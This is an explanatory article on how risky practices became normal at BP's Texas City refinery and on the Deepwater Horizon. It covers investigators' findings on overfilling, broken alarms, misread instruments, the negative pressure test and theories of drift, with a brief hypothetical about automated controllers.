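# Drift toward accepted risk at BP Texas City and on the Deepwater Horizon, and what an automated operator would have done

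## What happened in the two disasters, and what does drift toward accepted risk mean?

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The accident began when a distillation tower filled to the top with liquid. On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico after a cement seal leaked more than three miles below the sea surface. The oil and gas exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig working on the well, and killed 11 people. Investigators found that people at both sites had not followed written rules, had misread tests or had carried on with faulty instruments, and that some of these habits were routine long before the accidents. Safety researchers call this drift, a gradual move away from a safety rule or design limit in which each step comes to seem normal because nothing bad has followed.

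### The tower at Texas City

BP took over the Texas City refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1999. The explosion happened during the startup of the raffinate splitter, a 170-foot distillation tower in a unit that made high-octane ingredients for gasoline. The tower separated raffinate, a mixture of mostly straight-chain hydrocarbons, into lighter ones, which boil at lower temperatures, and heavier ones. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), raffinate entered near the tower's midpoint. A pump sent liquid from the bottom through a furnace and back into the tower, so that vapor rose through 70 trays while liquid ran down over them. Light vapor left at the top through a pipe that ran down the outside of the tower to the condensers. Heavy liquid left at the bottom through a level control valve, which in automatic mode held the liquid level steady,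 normally at about six and a half feet.

Starting such a tower means bringing a cold, empty column to the point where as much flows out as flows in. Under the written procedure, operators were to vent leftover nitrogen, pump in raffinate until the level transmitter read 50 percent, and set the level control valve to automatic so that heavy raffinate would flow to storage. They were then to use the furnace to heat the returning liquid to 275°F, by no more than 50°F an hour. The level transmitter, which showed operators the liquid level, covered a 5-foot span within the bottom 9 feet of the tower and could not measure anything higher. With the outlet shut, that morning's feed rate of 20,000 barrels a day, or 35,000 gallons an hour, would fill the 154,800-gallon tower in about four and a half hours. The company knew that startups were dangerous. In 1996, Amoco reviewed 15 years of operating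 data and concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than in normal operation.

If the pressure climbs too high, relief valves open to protect the tower. The splitter had three on the overhead pipe, 148 feet below the top of the tower, set to open at 40, 41 and 42 pounds per square inch (psi). They discharged into the blowdown drum, a 27-foot vessel with a tall stack open to the air. Its designers expected mostly vapor, which would rise up the stack and disperse while any liquid dropped to the bottom and drained into the sewer. The drum never had a flare system, which traps the liquid and burns the vapor.

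On March 23 the night crew began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. and stopped when the level transmitter read 99 percent, well above the level in the written procedure, as was common on that unit. The day shift resumed filling at 9:51 a.m. with the level control valve closed, after a muddled exchange about where the products should go. For about three hours raffinate went in and almost nothing came out, yet the transmitter reading fell from 97 percent to 78. At 1:04 p.m. it indicated 7.9 feet of liquid when the true level was 158. Operators had noticed high pressure at 12:41, vented some of it and begun to open the level control valve. Heavy raffinate began to flow out at 12:59, but it was hot and passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, so the liquid in the column swelled and approached boiling. At 1:14 it spilled into the overhead pipe, where its weight drove the pressure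 at the relief valves above 60 psi. The valves stayed open for six minutes and released about 51,900 gallons toward a drum and stack that could hold 22,800. Some ran off into the sewer, and about 7,600 gallons shot out of the top of the stack. This liquid evaporated as it fell, forming a cloud that ignited at 1:20 p.m., most likely at an idling diesel pickup 25 feet from the drum. The 15 people killed were all contractors who had no part in the startup and were working in or near trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum.

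### The well at Macondo

The Deepwater Horizon was drilling the Macondo well in nearly 5,000 feet of water, about 50 miles off Louisiana. BP held the lease and designed the well, Transocean owned the rig and supplied most of its crew, and Halliburton pumped the cement. Only seven of the 126 people on board worked for BP.

Oil and gas in deep rock are under high pressure, and a well gives them a path to the surface. Drilling mud, a dense fluid that fills the hole, holds them back as long as it presses on the rock harder than they press outward. If the mud is too heavy, it cracks the rock and drains away. This happened at Macondo on April 9 and led BP to stop drilling at 18,360 feet, short of its target. Cement holds back the oil and gas more permanently. The crew lines the well with steel pipe, called casing, and cementers pump cement down the inside, out of the bottom and up around the outside,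 where it hardens and should seal off the oil-bearing layer.

The blowout preventer is the last resort, a stack of valves on the seafloor more than five stories tall. Its rubber rings squeeze shut around the drill pipe, and one pair of its steel rams can cut the pipe and close the well. As the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) explains, it is a barrier only once closed, and the rams take 40 seconds to a minute to close. So it depends heavily on the crew noticing a kick, an unwanted flow of fluid or gas from the rock into the well, which becomes a blowout if nobody stops it. The crew has little time because gas expands as it rises, and a barrel of it at the Macondo wellhead could grow more than a hundredfold on the way to the rig.

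In April 2010 the crew had one job left, temporary abandonment: sealing the well so that the rig could leave and another could return later to produce from it. BP's plan replaced the mud in the top 8,367 feet with seawater, including all the mud in the riser, the pipe between the seafloor and the rig. The effect is easy to work out. A column of fluid exerts about 0.052 psi per foot of depth for each pound per gallon of density. The mud weighed about 14.0 pounds per gallon and seawater weighs about 8.6, so the change removes

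0.052 × (14.0 − 8.6) × 8,367 ≈ 2,350 psi

from the bottom of the well, the same figure as in the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*. With that much pressure gone, the fluid in the well could no longer hold back the oil, and everything would rest on the cement. Hence the negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside a well in advance to see whether oil or gas leaks in past the cement.

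Halliburton pumped the cement on April 19. The crew began the negative pressure test at 5 p.m. on April 20, and by 8 p.m. BP's supervisors on the rig and the Transocean crew had accepted the well as sealed, despite pressure readings that pointed to a leak. At 8:02 they reopened the blowout preventer and continued replacing mud with seawater. By about 8:50 the fluid in the well had become too light to hold back the oil and gas, which began to flow in past the failed cement. The pressure data showed signs of this from 9:01, but the crew seems to have recognized the kick only when mud spewed onto the rig floor, between 9:40 and 9:43. They closed one of the blowout preventer's rubber rings and sent the flow to a separator built for small amounts of gas. By then gas was already above the blowout preventer and rising fast through the riser. The first explosion came at about 9:49 p.m. An automatic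 system that should have cut the pipe and sealed the well failed, and the rig sank. Besides the 11 dead, 17 people were seriously injured, and the well released 4 million barrels of oil, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016).

### Who investigated

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents and recommends changes, examined both disasters. Its investigators reached Texas City the morning after the accident. They interviewed 370 witnesses, tested the instruments and pulled process data from five years of earlier startups. Those older data are the most valuable evidence on drift because they allow a comparison between the day of the accident and ordinary days. The board modeled the inquiry on the investigation of the space shuttle Columbia, which had treated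 NASA's organization as a cause equal in importance to the physical failure.

In August 2005 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged BP to convene an independent panel on safety at its American refineries. BP formed and funded the panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker, and the Baker Panel reported in January 2007. It found "toleration of serious deviations from safe operating practices" among the problems at BP's five U.S. refineries. The panel's task did not include finding the root causes of the explosion (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2007), so its findings are good evidence about the company's habits but only indirect evidence about what happened on March 23. BP had published its own account of the explosion in December 2005.

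After the Macondo blowout, President Obama created a national commission and gave it six months from its first meeting to examine the disaster's root causes. The commission appointed a lawyer, Fred Bartlit, as Chief Counsel to investigate the technical, managerial and regulatory causes. Congress did not give the commission power to compel testimony, so Bartlit's team relied on cooperation. The team judged that lacking this power had not meaningfully hindered its work. The deadline was a greater constraint, because both the commission and its Chief Counsel had to publish before engineers had finished testing the recovered blowout preventer.

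The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had that evidence. It began investigating Macondo in July 2010, after members of Congress asked it to because of its work on BP at Texas City. Transocean disputed its authority in court for years, and the board did not complete the full investigation until 2016. By then it could conclude that the drill pipe had buckled inside the blowout preventer, which kept the cutting rams from closing fully. These later findings on the blowout preventer should take precedence over the earlier ones.

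The companies also investigated themselves. BP released its *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* on September 8, 2010 (Hubbard and Embrey, 2010), and Transocean produced its own report. Their investigators had the closest access to company staff and records, but the firms also faced liability in the billions, and they did not always agree. BP's and Transocean's investigators concluded that the oil had come up inside the casing, through the cement at its bottom. Halliburton, which had supplied that cement, kept arguing that a seal higher up had lifted and let oil up the outside. Bartlit's team agreed with BP and Transocean, partly because later sampling found drilling mud still in place outside the casing, where flowing oil would have flushed it away.

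Normal practice is harder to establish for the rig than for the refinery. Transocean's full set of well data sank with the Deepwater Horizon, and several of the men who made the last decisions died on the rig. For Texas City, there are records of 19 earlier startups.

### What drift means

Cheryl MacKenzie, who led the human factors analysis at Texas City for the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, summed up the refinery as a place where "procedural workarounds were accepted as normal." On Macondo, the board described a gap between how designers and managers imagine the work and how the crew does it. The usual explanations of how such a gap develops come from three older works about other accidents and industries.

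In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard. Hot gas had been damaging the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. Engineers analyzed the damage, found grounds to call it tolerable, and recorded it as an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flew again. They then took each safe return as evidence that the risk was acceptable, and compared new damage with the previous damage rather than with the original design. In January 1986 a joint failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan argues that the people involved were mostly following the rules. They held the reviews and kept the paperwork in order while the standard they were applying shifted.

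Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, gave a more mechanical account in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as an area with three edges. The firm goes broke beyond the first, the staff cannot cope with the workload beyond the second, and the work is unsafe beyond the third. Managers push for lower costs, and workers find easier ways to do the job through daily trial and error. Both pressures move the work toward the third edge, even if nobody makes a reckless decision. That edge is the hardest to see, and extra layers of protection can hide it further because a breach of one layer usually has no visible effect.

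In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a U.S. Army officer and organizational scholar, examined how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. He called the underlying process practical drift, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Rules written for the worst case feel clumsy on ordinary days, so each group trims them to suit its own work. The helicopter crews, for example, had become used to staying on a different radio frequency from the fighters in the area. These changes do little harm until the groups suddenly depend on one another and each assumes that the others still follow the written rules.

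These accounts overlap, but an investigator would look for different evidence under each. Under Vaughan's, it would be a paper trail of reviews and signatures. Under Rasmussen's, it would be signs of pressure from cost or workload, possibly with no recorded decision at all. Under Snook's, it would be two groups with different ideas of how a job is done. All three accounts require a history, so a step that nobody had taken before the day of the accident is not drift, even if it was dangerous. In hindsight, though, almost any rule broken in the hours before an accident can look like drift. People disagree about how much of Texas City and Macondo the idea explains.

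An invented example shows how drift differs from a single error or a bad design. A warehouse requires workers to weigh every load before it goes on the freight elevator, and the limit is 500 kilograms. One morning the cable snaps under 700. If a tired worker misread the scale, the cause is a single error, and a colleague looking over his shoulder would have stopped him. If the cable had snapped under 450 kilograms because the manufacturer made it too thin, the cause would be bad design, and weighing the load would not have prevented the accident. With drift, the problem starts a year earlier, on a busy day when the crew skips the scale for a load that looks about right and nothing happens. Skipping the scale becomes usual, the loads creep up to 550 and then 650 kilograms, and new hires learn to fill the elevator to a chalk mark on the wall. By the morning of the accident, a colleague looking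 over the worker's shoulder would have helped him load the elevator instead of stopping him.

An automated elevator controller that enforced the written limit would have refused the 700 kilograms, but it would have sent up the 450 and broken the thin cable, just as the crew did. A controller that had learned what a normal load is from the past year's records might well have accepted the 700. For the refinery and the rig, where far more was at stake, we can also ask which dangerous practices had become normal and what an automated operator that followed the written procedure would have done about each.

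## Why did operators at Texas City routinely overfill the tower?

Operators started the raffinate splitter with more liquid than the written procedure allowed because they were afraid of running out. They knew that too little liquid could damage the furnace and halt the startup, but nobody had taught them what too much could do. The practice went back to at least 2000, and the refinery's computers had recorded it.

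### The procedure and the practice

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board studied control system data from 19 startups of the tower between April 2000 and March 2005. The last one ended in the explosion, which leaves 18 earlier ones for comparison.

| | Written procedure | The 19 startups | March 23, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid level | 50 percent on the transmitter, about 6.5 feet | Above the transmitter's range in 15, and for more than an hour in 8 | 99 percent after the night filling; 158 feet by 1:04 p.m. |
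| Outlet valve | Automatic, set to hold 50 percent | Often in manual | Shut from the restart of the feed until 12:42 p.m. |
| Temperature of the liquid returning from the furnace | 275°F | Higher in most; above 290°F in 5 | Up to 307°F |
| Heating rate | No more than 50°F an hour | Above 100°F an hour in most; above 150°F in 6 | 73°F an hour |
| Pressure | Alarm at 32 psi | Above the alarm point in 14; above 40 psi in 9 | 33 psi at 12:41 p.m.; 63 psi after the overflow |

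Only one of the 19 startups kept both the level within the transmitter's range and the pressure within the alarm limit. The liquid rose above the high-level alarm point (72 percent) 65 times and spent more than 50 hours above it in total. The level also went through an average of three large swings per startup. Most of the startups had severe swings, though the board's report gives the number as 18 in one passage and 14 in another.

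By these measures, much of what the crew did on March 23 was ordinary. They even heated the tower more slowly than usual, though still faster than the procedure allowed. But the liquid rose higher that day than in any of the earlier startups, so the habit of overfilling cannot be the whole explanation.

The night shift's overfilling supplied little of the liquid that later overflowed. The tower was 12.5 feet wide inside, so each foot of height held about 920 gallons. The night shift left the liquid at about 13 feet instead of 6.5, an excess of about 6,000 gallons, which the morning's feed could have supplied in ten minutes. The day shift then added about 2,500 barrels, or 105,000 gallons, before anything came out, according to BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005). But the night filling raised the liquid above the transmitter's range, where the operators had no ready way to tell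 how much the tower held. They had worked in that condition during most of the earlier startups too.

### Why too much liquid seemed safer

Operators started with extra liquid in the tower to keep the level from falling too low during startup. The level usually fell when they started the pumps, because liquid moved out of the tower to fill the rest of the equipment, and then it swung up and down. If it fell too low, the pump at the bottom of the tower had nothing to send through the furnace, and furnace tubes can overheat without liquid in them. A safety device would cut off the fuel when the flow dropped, which protected the tubes but also stopped the startup. To avoid this, operators also switched the outlet valve from automatic to manual control until the level steadied.

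Operators gave this explanation after the accident, when they had good reason to present their actions as normal, but the computer records support it. Over the 19 startups, the low-level alarm went off only nine times, for a little over five hours in total. It was set at 35 percent, closer to the prescribed 50 percent than the high-level alarm's 72. If the level had been swinging evenly around 50 percent, the low alarm should have gone off more often than the high one. It went off about a seventh as often, so the operators were almost certainly keeping the level high on purpose.

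The day-shift operator who ran the tower from the central control room had six years' experience at the controls and had taken part in four startups in the previous five years. He told investigators that he could not recall a startup with the level as low as 50 percent. A reading of 97 percent seemed normal to him, and he believed the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the transmitter's range, so in practice he used the top of that range as his limit instead of the written level.

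His training gave him no reason to think otherwise. The two-day troubleshooting course for control room operators did not cover the consequences of overfilling a tower. Most other training was on the job, where a trainee went over the startup procedure only if a startup took place during his training. The unit's safe operating limits did not include a maximum liquid level for any of its three distillation towers. The startup procedure included a step for opening the outlet to storage but no explanation of why that step mattered for safety. It also had no instruction to calculate a material balance, which compares what flows into a vessel with what flows out. On March 23 that calculation would have been simple because almost nothing was flowing out.

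In February 1994, operators in the same unit overfilled another tower, 115 feet tall, when blocked bottom pumps kept liquid from leaving. The level reading stuck at 91 percent while they struggled for 24 hours to bring the level down. Relief valves opened, and a large amount of flammable vapor came out of the blowdown stack. Amoco, which then owned the refinery, investigated, but eleven years later neither that tower nor the raffinate splitter had a high-level limit.

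### How the written procedure lost its authority

Operators had reason not to take the procedure literally. In early 2003 BP lowered the settings of the splitter's relief valves from 70 psi to between 40 and 42, because corrosion had thinned the tower's wall. The startup procedure BP revised that October still called for a nitrogen leak test at 50 psi, enough to open the relief valves at their new settings. In March 2005 the crew sensibly tested at 22.5 psi, which BP listed as a departure from the procedure. Earlier that month the unit's superintendent had certified, as managers did every year, that all the unit's procedures were current and accurate.

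The procedure also didn't address the swings in level, which were the main difficulty of starting the tower. Gaps like this tend to lead to what the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, using a phrase from the psychologist James Reason, calls "necessary violations", meaning departures from procedure that people have to make to get the job done. Managers at Texas City made such departures easy by letting operators and supervisors add, alter or remove steps, or write "N/A" beside a step and use another method. Company policy required a management of change review, a check for new hazards, before anyone modified a startup procedure, but managers did not enforce the policy. The procedure's opening lines described it as "a guide for the safe and efficient startup" of the unit, although under federal safety rules it was a set of required instructions.

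Amoco had even made one departure from procedure easier. Operators were supposed to vent leftover nitrogen and vapor into a closed gas system. Instead, they pulled a chain that opened an 8-inch valve to the blowdown drum, which vented to the open air. During a startup in May 1995, someone left this valve open for more than 20 hours, and flammable vapor poured out of the stack. The incident report recommended a review to minimize or eliminate this use of the valve. Amoco kept the chain and marked "open" and "closed" where it came through the decking, so that operators could use it more reliably. Operators vented the tower this way in most of the startups between 2000 and 2005.

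Nobody investigated the startups. BP's rules required a report whenever relief valves released material to the blowdown drum. In two startups after the beginning of 2003, the pressure exceeded the valves' new settings and probably opened them, but neither startup led to an inquiry. Managers had access to the computer records, but engineers and supervisors said they had not known about the departures from procedure. BP had a program for recording when a unit ran outside its limits, and the refinery's managers cited it when assuring the parent company about safety. But nobody had activated the feature that reported to operations managers, and the program would not have recorded the overfilling because the splitter had no upper level limit.

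BP treated none of the 18 earlier startups as abnormal. When operators filled the tower to the top of the transmitter's range, the unit ran and nobody complained. Nobody at Texas City had formally reviewed the risk and accepted it, whereas the shuttle engineers in Vaughan's account had done so with the risk they faced.

### The night filling, the handover and the full tanks

BP's supervisors decided to begin the startup on the night of March 22. The night lead operator filled the tower from a small control room near the equipment, while a colleague in the central control room ran two other units. He did not use the startup procedure and left no record of completed steps. A little after 3 a.m. he stopped the feed and left the outlet valve shut for the next crew. The procedure covered only a continuous startup, so it had no instructions for stopping partway or for another crew to resume. He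 briefly described his work to his supervisor and to the colleague in the central control room, then went home shortly before 5 a.m., about an hour early.

The entry in the central logbook read, "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." In the refinery's jargon, to pack equipment is to fill it. The day shift's control room operator arrived soon after 6 a.m. and learned little more than this, because the man he relieved had not done the filling. He thought the entry meant that only the tower held liquid, but the pipes and heat exchangers were full too. This mistake probably mattered, because if the other equipment had been empty, the level in the tower would have dropped once the pumps started. He therefore had a reason to want plenty of liquid in the tower and to expect a falling reading, which the faulty transmitter showed for the next three hours.

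BP had already dealt with poor handovers at another site. In the early 1990s its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland studied how shifts passed on information and found that operators wrote in plain lined notebooks with no guidance. Some wrote a lot and others hardly anything. Grangemouth introduced logbooks with set headings for safety, maintenance problems and unfinished work, and trained both the outgoing and incoming shifts. Operators then recorded more of what the next shift needed. Texas City did not adopt the practice. In 2005 it had no policy on shift communication, and the unit's logbooks were much like Grangemouth's old ones.

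The day supervisor who knew the unit arrived more than an hour late and spoke to nobody from the night shift. He did not go through the startup procedure with his crew, though the procedure required it. He gave the outside operators the version for startup after major maintenance. The control room operator printed a different version, for startup after a temporary outage, and hardly used it. A trainee initialed steps because he had been told to, without knowing whether anyone had carried them out.

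The shift director told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that the early meeting of shift directors had ended with the understanding that the tower would not start up that morning, because the raffinate storage tanks seemed to be full. A second day supervisor, who had no experience with the unit, heard that the startup was off. Nobody told the crew, and the first supervisor announced that the startup would go ahead.

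The crew was told about the tanks, but the message was confused. The day lead operator passed on instructions by phone and radio while organizing contractors and training two newcomers. He believed he had said that the light raffinate could not go to its usual tank and should join the heavy raffinate. The outside operators set their valves to do that, but the control room operator thought he had been told to keep the heavy raffinate out of storage. Nobody wrote the instruction down. The board concluded that the misunderstanding was probably about which tanks were full, and a tank log from the day before recorded that the heavy raffinate tanks were filling up.

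At about 9:40 a.m. the control room operator opened the outlet valve for three minutes, then closed it again. He was following an instruction he thought he had received, and he was also keeping the level high to protect the furnace, as was usual on the unit. In the early afternoon, worried by the lack of outflow, he reopened the valve, and heavy raffinate was soon flowing to storage at 27,500 barrels a day. The tanks still had room, because the flow continued for a while even after the explosion.

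### BP's inquiry and the Chemical Safety Board's reply

BP issued an interim report in May 2005 and a final one in December. A BP executive from outside the refining business led the inquiry, and six Texas City employees, three of them union members, served on his team. They compared the crew's actions with the procedure step by step. In the interim report, they conceded that the procedure was out of date but concluded that the accident would not have happened if the crew had followed it or if someone had intervened earlier.

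The final report singled out one departure from procedure, which was that operators fed and heated the tower without letting heavy raffinate out. BP's team concluded that the accident would not have happened if the outflow had begun as soon as the feed resumed, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*. By the early afternoon, opening the outlet only made matters worse, and the operators should have shut off the furnace and the feed instead.

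BP's team attributed only part of what happened to the crew. EHS Today's *BP* (2005), a news article on the team's final report, quotes the finding that the supervisors' absence "had become custom and practice on what was viewed as a routine operation." The team found no evidence that anyone had knowingly put others at risk and judged that the reasons for the crew's behavior had been "many years in the making".

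In its 2007 reply, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board agreed that the operators' errors were among the immediate causes, but objected to BP's emphasis on following procedures that the refinery's managers had not insisted on. Managers had accepted departures from the procedures in earlier startups, let them go out of date and failed to enforce the management of change policy. The board quoted the safety engineer Trevor Kletz, who said that blaming accidents on human failing is like blaming falls on gravity, which is true but doesn't help prevent them. It also cited industry guidance that ranks written procedures as the least reliable kind of safeguard, because they depend on people making the right decision every time, sometimes when tired or under stress.

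BP was right about the outlet valve. The transmitter never read below 78 percent before the overflow, so a valve in automatic mode, set to hold the level at 50 percent, would have stayed open. BP's broader claim about following the procedure is weaker. A crew that followed every line would have opened the relief valves during the nitrogen test. The procedure also gave no guidance on resuming a half-finished startup or on where to send the products if a tank was full.

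The board's case is strongest on the high level, manual control of the valve, fast heating and venting, because five years of data show that these were usual. It is weaker on the closed outlet, which the evidence suggests was largely due to a misunderstood instruction that morning. Still, the usual practice made that mistake harder to catch, because a valve under manual control and a reading of 97 percent looked normal to an operator who had never seen the tower started at 50 percent.

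## Why did the alarms and instruments at Texas City not stop the filling?

The raffinate splitter had two high-level alarms. One sounded ten hours before the explosion, but nobody took it as a warning because it went off in most startups. The other was broken. The level transmitter gave a false reading, and the sight glass for checking it was too dirty to see through. No device would shut off the feed if the tower overfilled. People at the refinery had reported several of these faults before the startup.

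### The two alarms on the tower

The first alarm used the level transmitter's signal and sounded when the reading reached 72 percent, or 7.6 feet. It went off at 3:09 a.m. on March 23, while the night lead operator was filling the tower, and the night shift acknowledged it. It stayed active until the explosion because the reading never dropped below 72 percent. The day shift's control room operator remembered seeing it on his screen, already acknowledged, when he arrived. Crews expected this alarm because they overfilled the tower on purpose, and it looked the same whether the tower held 9 feet of liquid or 158 feet.

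The second alarm was a switch wired independently of the transmitter so that it would still work if the transmitter failed. It should have sounded at 7.9 feet, equivalent to a reading of about 78 percent. The night shift filled the tower well past that point, but the alarm did not sound, and the failure went unreported because nobody noticed it.

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, plant records showed several reports of trouble with the alarm switch in the two years before the accident. A technician replaced a part, but the switch still did not work. Further repairs were impossible because the isolation valves, which cut an instrument off from the tower so that someone can open it safely, were leaking. Maintenance staff closed several work orders for the alarm anyway, including one with no labor or materials charged to it. BP let them close a job even if the work was unfinished.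 When investigators later took the switch apart, they found worn and misaligned parts that jammed.

The silent switch also misled the control room operator, who took its silence as confirmation that the level had fallen as liquid moved into the rest of the equipment. But from 10 a.m. to 1 p.m. the transmitter read between 97 and 79 percent, always above the point at which the switch should have sounded, so at least one of the two instruments had to be wrong. To see this, he would have needed to know the switch's set point, which was not in the startup procedure, the control system data or the training materials. Investigators had to calculate it after the accident.

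### The sight glass and the blowdown drum alarm

A sight glass is a window in the side of a vessel that lets someone standing next to it see the liquid level. The splitter had two near the bottom, but dark residue inside them had made them unreadable for years. The control room operator knew this, so he did not ask anyone outside to check the level. Even clean glasses were too low to show a level of 158 feet, but liquid at the top of the glass would have contradicted the transmitter's reading of 80 percent. Technicians also needed the glasses to calibrate the transmitter, since they had no other way to compare its reading with the real level.

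The last alarm was on the blowdown drum. When the pressure jumped at 1:14 p.m., liquid was pouring toward the drum at about 8,500 gallons a minute, but the control room operator announced over the radio that the drum's high-level alarm had not sounded. The crew concluded that leftover gas, or a lack of liquid returning to the top of the tower, was causing the pressure. The alarm's float should have risen with the liquid, but it had a hole in it and had filled up. The alarm registered in the control system only at the moment of the explosion, along with hundreds of others.

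Unlike the instruments on the tower, this alarm was on BP's list of critical equipment, and technicians tested it every six months. They usually pushed the float up with a metal rod, which showed that the switch would respond if the float rose, but not that liquid would lift the float. The manufacturer recommended raising the liquid in the alarm's chamber instead, which would have revealed the defect. BP's database of critical alarms also had the wrong name for it, "Cooling Tower Sump Low Level."

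No alarm could have prevented the release once the drum began to fill, but the board believed that a working one might have prompted the operators to sound the emergency alarm, so that some people could have left the area. The board estimated that liquid reached the drum 46 seconds after the relief valves began to open and that the vapor ignited more than five minutes later. The operators learned of the overflow from a radio message when liquid was already coming out of the stack. They shut off the furnace fuel five seconds before the explosion but had no time to sound the emergency alarm.

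### Why the level reading fell as the tower filled

The level transmitter contained a heavy cylinder, called a displacer, hanging in the liquid. The liquid pushes up on the cylinder with a force equal to the weight of the liquid displaced, so the force depends on how much of the cylinder is submerged and on the liquid's density. If the density stays the same, a change in the force means a change in level. Once the cylinder is completely submerged, more liquid above it adds no lift, and only a change in density can alter the reading.

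Raffinate becomes less dense as it heats up. Engineers express its density as specific gravity, the density relative to water. Tests after the accident showed that the transmitter, when fully submerged, read 100 percent in a liquid with a specific gravity of 0.705. In any other liquid that covered it, the reading would be roughly

100 percent × (specific gravity ÷ 0.705).

Cold raffinate has a specific gravity of about 0.67, which gives a level reading of 95 percent. At 300°F, the temperature at the bottom of the tower when it overflowed, its specific gravity is about 0.55, which gives the 78 percent shown at 1:04 p.m. The transmitter was working as designed. The reading fell because the liquid was getting warmer, and the operator took this for a falling level.

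The board reconstructed the true levels afterward:

| Time on March 23 | Transmitter reading | Level the reading implied | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the night filling | 99 percent | 9.0 feet | 13 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93 percent | 8.7 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88 percent | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80 percent | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78 percent | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

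Between 11:16 and 1:04 the liquid rose 91 feet while the indicated level fell by about 9 inches. The operator expected a slow decline as the tower warmed up, whereas a reading stuck at 99 percent might have aroused suspicion.

The transmitter was also out of calibration. The data sheet that technicians should have used to set it dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process and held a different liquid. The sheet was in an engineer's office, and technicians did not normally receive it with their work orders. If they had set the transmitter for hot raffinate, with a specific gravity of 0.55, the reading would have risen to about 120 percent when cold raffinate covered the displacer, and would have stayed at or near the top of the scale all morning. That might have alerted the control room operator, but the transmitter still could not have shown how high the liquid was, and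 crews were used to working above its range.

### The calculation that would have exposed the error

A material balance would have revealed the overfilling without any level instrument. The feed resumed at 9:51 a.m. at about 20,000 barrels a day, and heavy raffinate did not start flowing out until 12:59 p.m., 188 minutes later. A day has 1,440 minutes and a barrel holds 42 gallons, so the tower received

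20,000 × (188 ÷ 1,440) × 42 ≈ 110,000 gallons.

This is close to the 105,000 gallons that BP's investigators arrived at. The night shift had left about 12,000 gallons in the tower, which brings the total to 122,000, nearly four-fifths of the tower's 154,800-gallon capacity. At 920 gallons per foot, that much cold liquid would stand about 130 feet high. Using the recorded flows up to 1:13 p.m., the U.S. Chemical Safety Board calculated that the liquid would stand 143 feet high if cold and 161 feet high after expanding with the heat.

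The error would have shown up much earlier. Every ten minutes the feed added about 6 feet of liquid, more than the 5-foot span the transmitter could measure. By 11:16 a.m. the tower had taken in nearly 50,000 gallons, enough to raise the level by 54 feet. Adding the 13 feet left by the night shift gives 67 feet, which matches the board's reconstruction, but the transmitter's reading at that time corresponded to less than 9 feet.

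The flow meter was also faulty and could have confused the calculation. After the operator closed the outlet valve at about 9:43 a.m., the meter still showed more than 4,000 barrels a day leaving the tower. He told investigators that he knew the valve was shut. Even someone who believed the meter, and assumed that the flow continued at 4,100 barrels a day until 12:59, would have calculated a level of more than 100 feet.

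The control screens did not make the imbalance easy to see. The flow into the unit appeared on one page and the flow of products out of it on another, and the system did not calculate the difference. The raffinate section alone had several pages, and the overview page for the whole unit left out much of the detail. The operator could divide his eight monitors into as many as 20 windows, and he was running two other process units from the same desk.

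The board considered this a poor design that kept the operator from recognizing the need to send liquid to storage. Showing the two flows side by side would probably have helped, but he already knew that feed was going in and the outlet was shut. The larger obstacle was that the level appeared to be falling, so he had no reason to do a calculation nobody had taught him.

The oil industry had already received a warning about such displays. In July 1994, operators at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, pumped liquid into a distillation tower for several hours while its outlet was shut. Their instruments gave false readings for the valve, the level and the outflow, and their screens showed the plant only in separate sections, without a material balance. Explosions and a fire followed. In 1997 Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, recommended that control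 systems include an overview of the process and, where appropriate, a summary of the material balance. It also recommended a device to shut off a tower's feed automatically. It addressed these lessons to the whole British refining industry, including BP.

### Checks that supervisors signed for and a review that nobody held

BP could have fixed the instruments during the month-long maintenance shutdown before the startup. Operations staff reported that the level transmitter was inaccurate and the sight glass unreadable. The leaking isolation valves were added to the job list on March 10, and workers replaced them, which made it possible to remove and repair the transmitter. But supervisors decided there was too little time left and postponed the repair until after the startup. The sight glass stayed dirty too. Those running the startup did not know that the transmitter's reading was false.

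Operators also found a faulty valve that should have vented leftover gas from the tower's overhead system to a closed gas system. On February 26 and March 22 they tried to move it from the control room, and colleagues outside saw that it did not respond. They told a supervisor, but nobody wrote a work order. The same supervisor then signed the step in the startup procedure confirming that all control valves worked. The faulty valve did not cause the overfilling, but under BP's procedures the unit should not have started until the valve worked.

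The startup procedure also required a test of all alarms and instruments. On March 22, technicians had begun checking the critical alarms when a supervisor told them to stop because the unit was starting up and there was no time. Most of the alarms had not been tested, but he initialed the step as complete. If he had left the line blank, anyone reading the procedure could have seen that the work was unfinished.

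A more thorough check, the pre-startup safety review, did not take place. A technical team led by the operations superintendent should have confirmed that the alarms worked, that the instruments were calibrated, that the crew had gone over the startup procedure, and that everyone not involved in the startup had left the unit and those next to it. The refinery's operations manager and process safety manager had to sign the checklists before anyone could start the unit.

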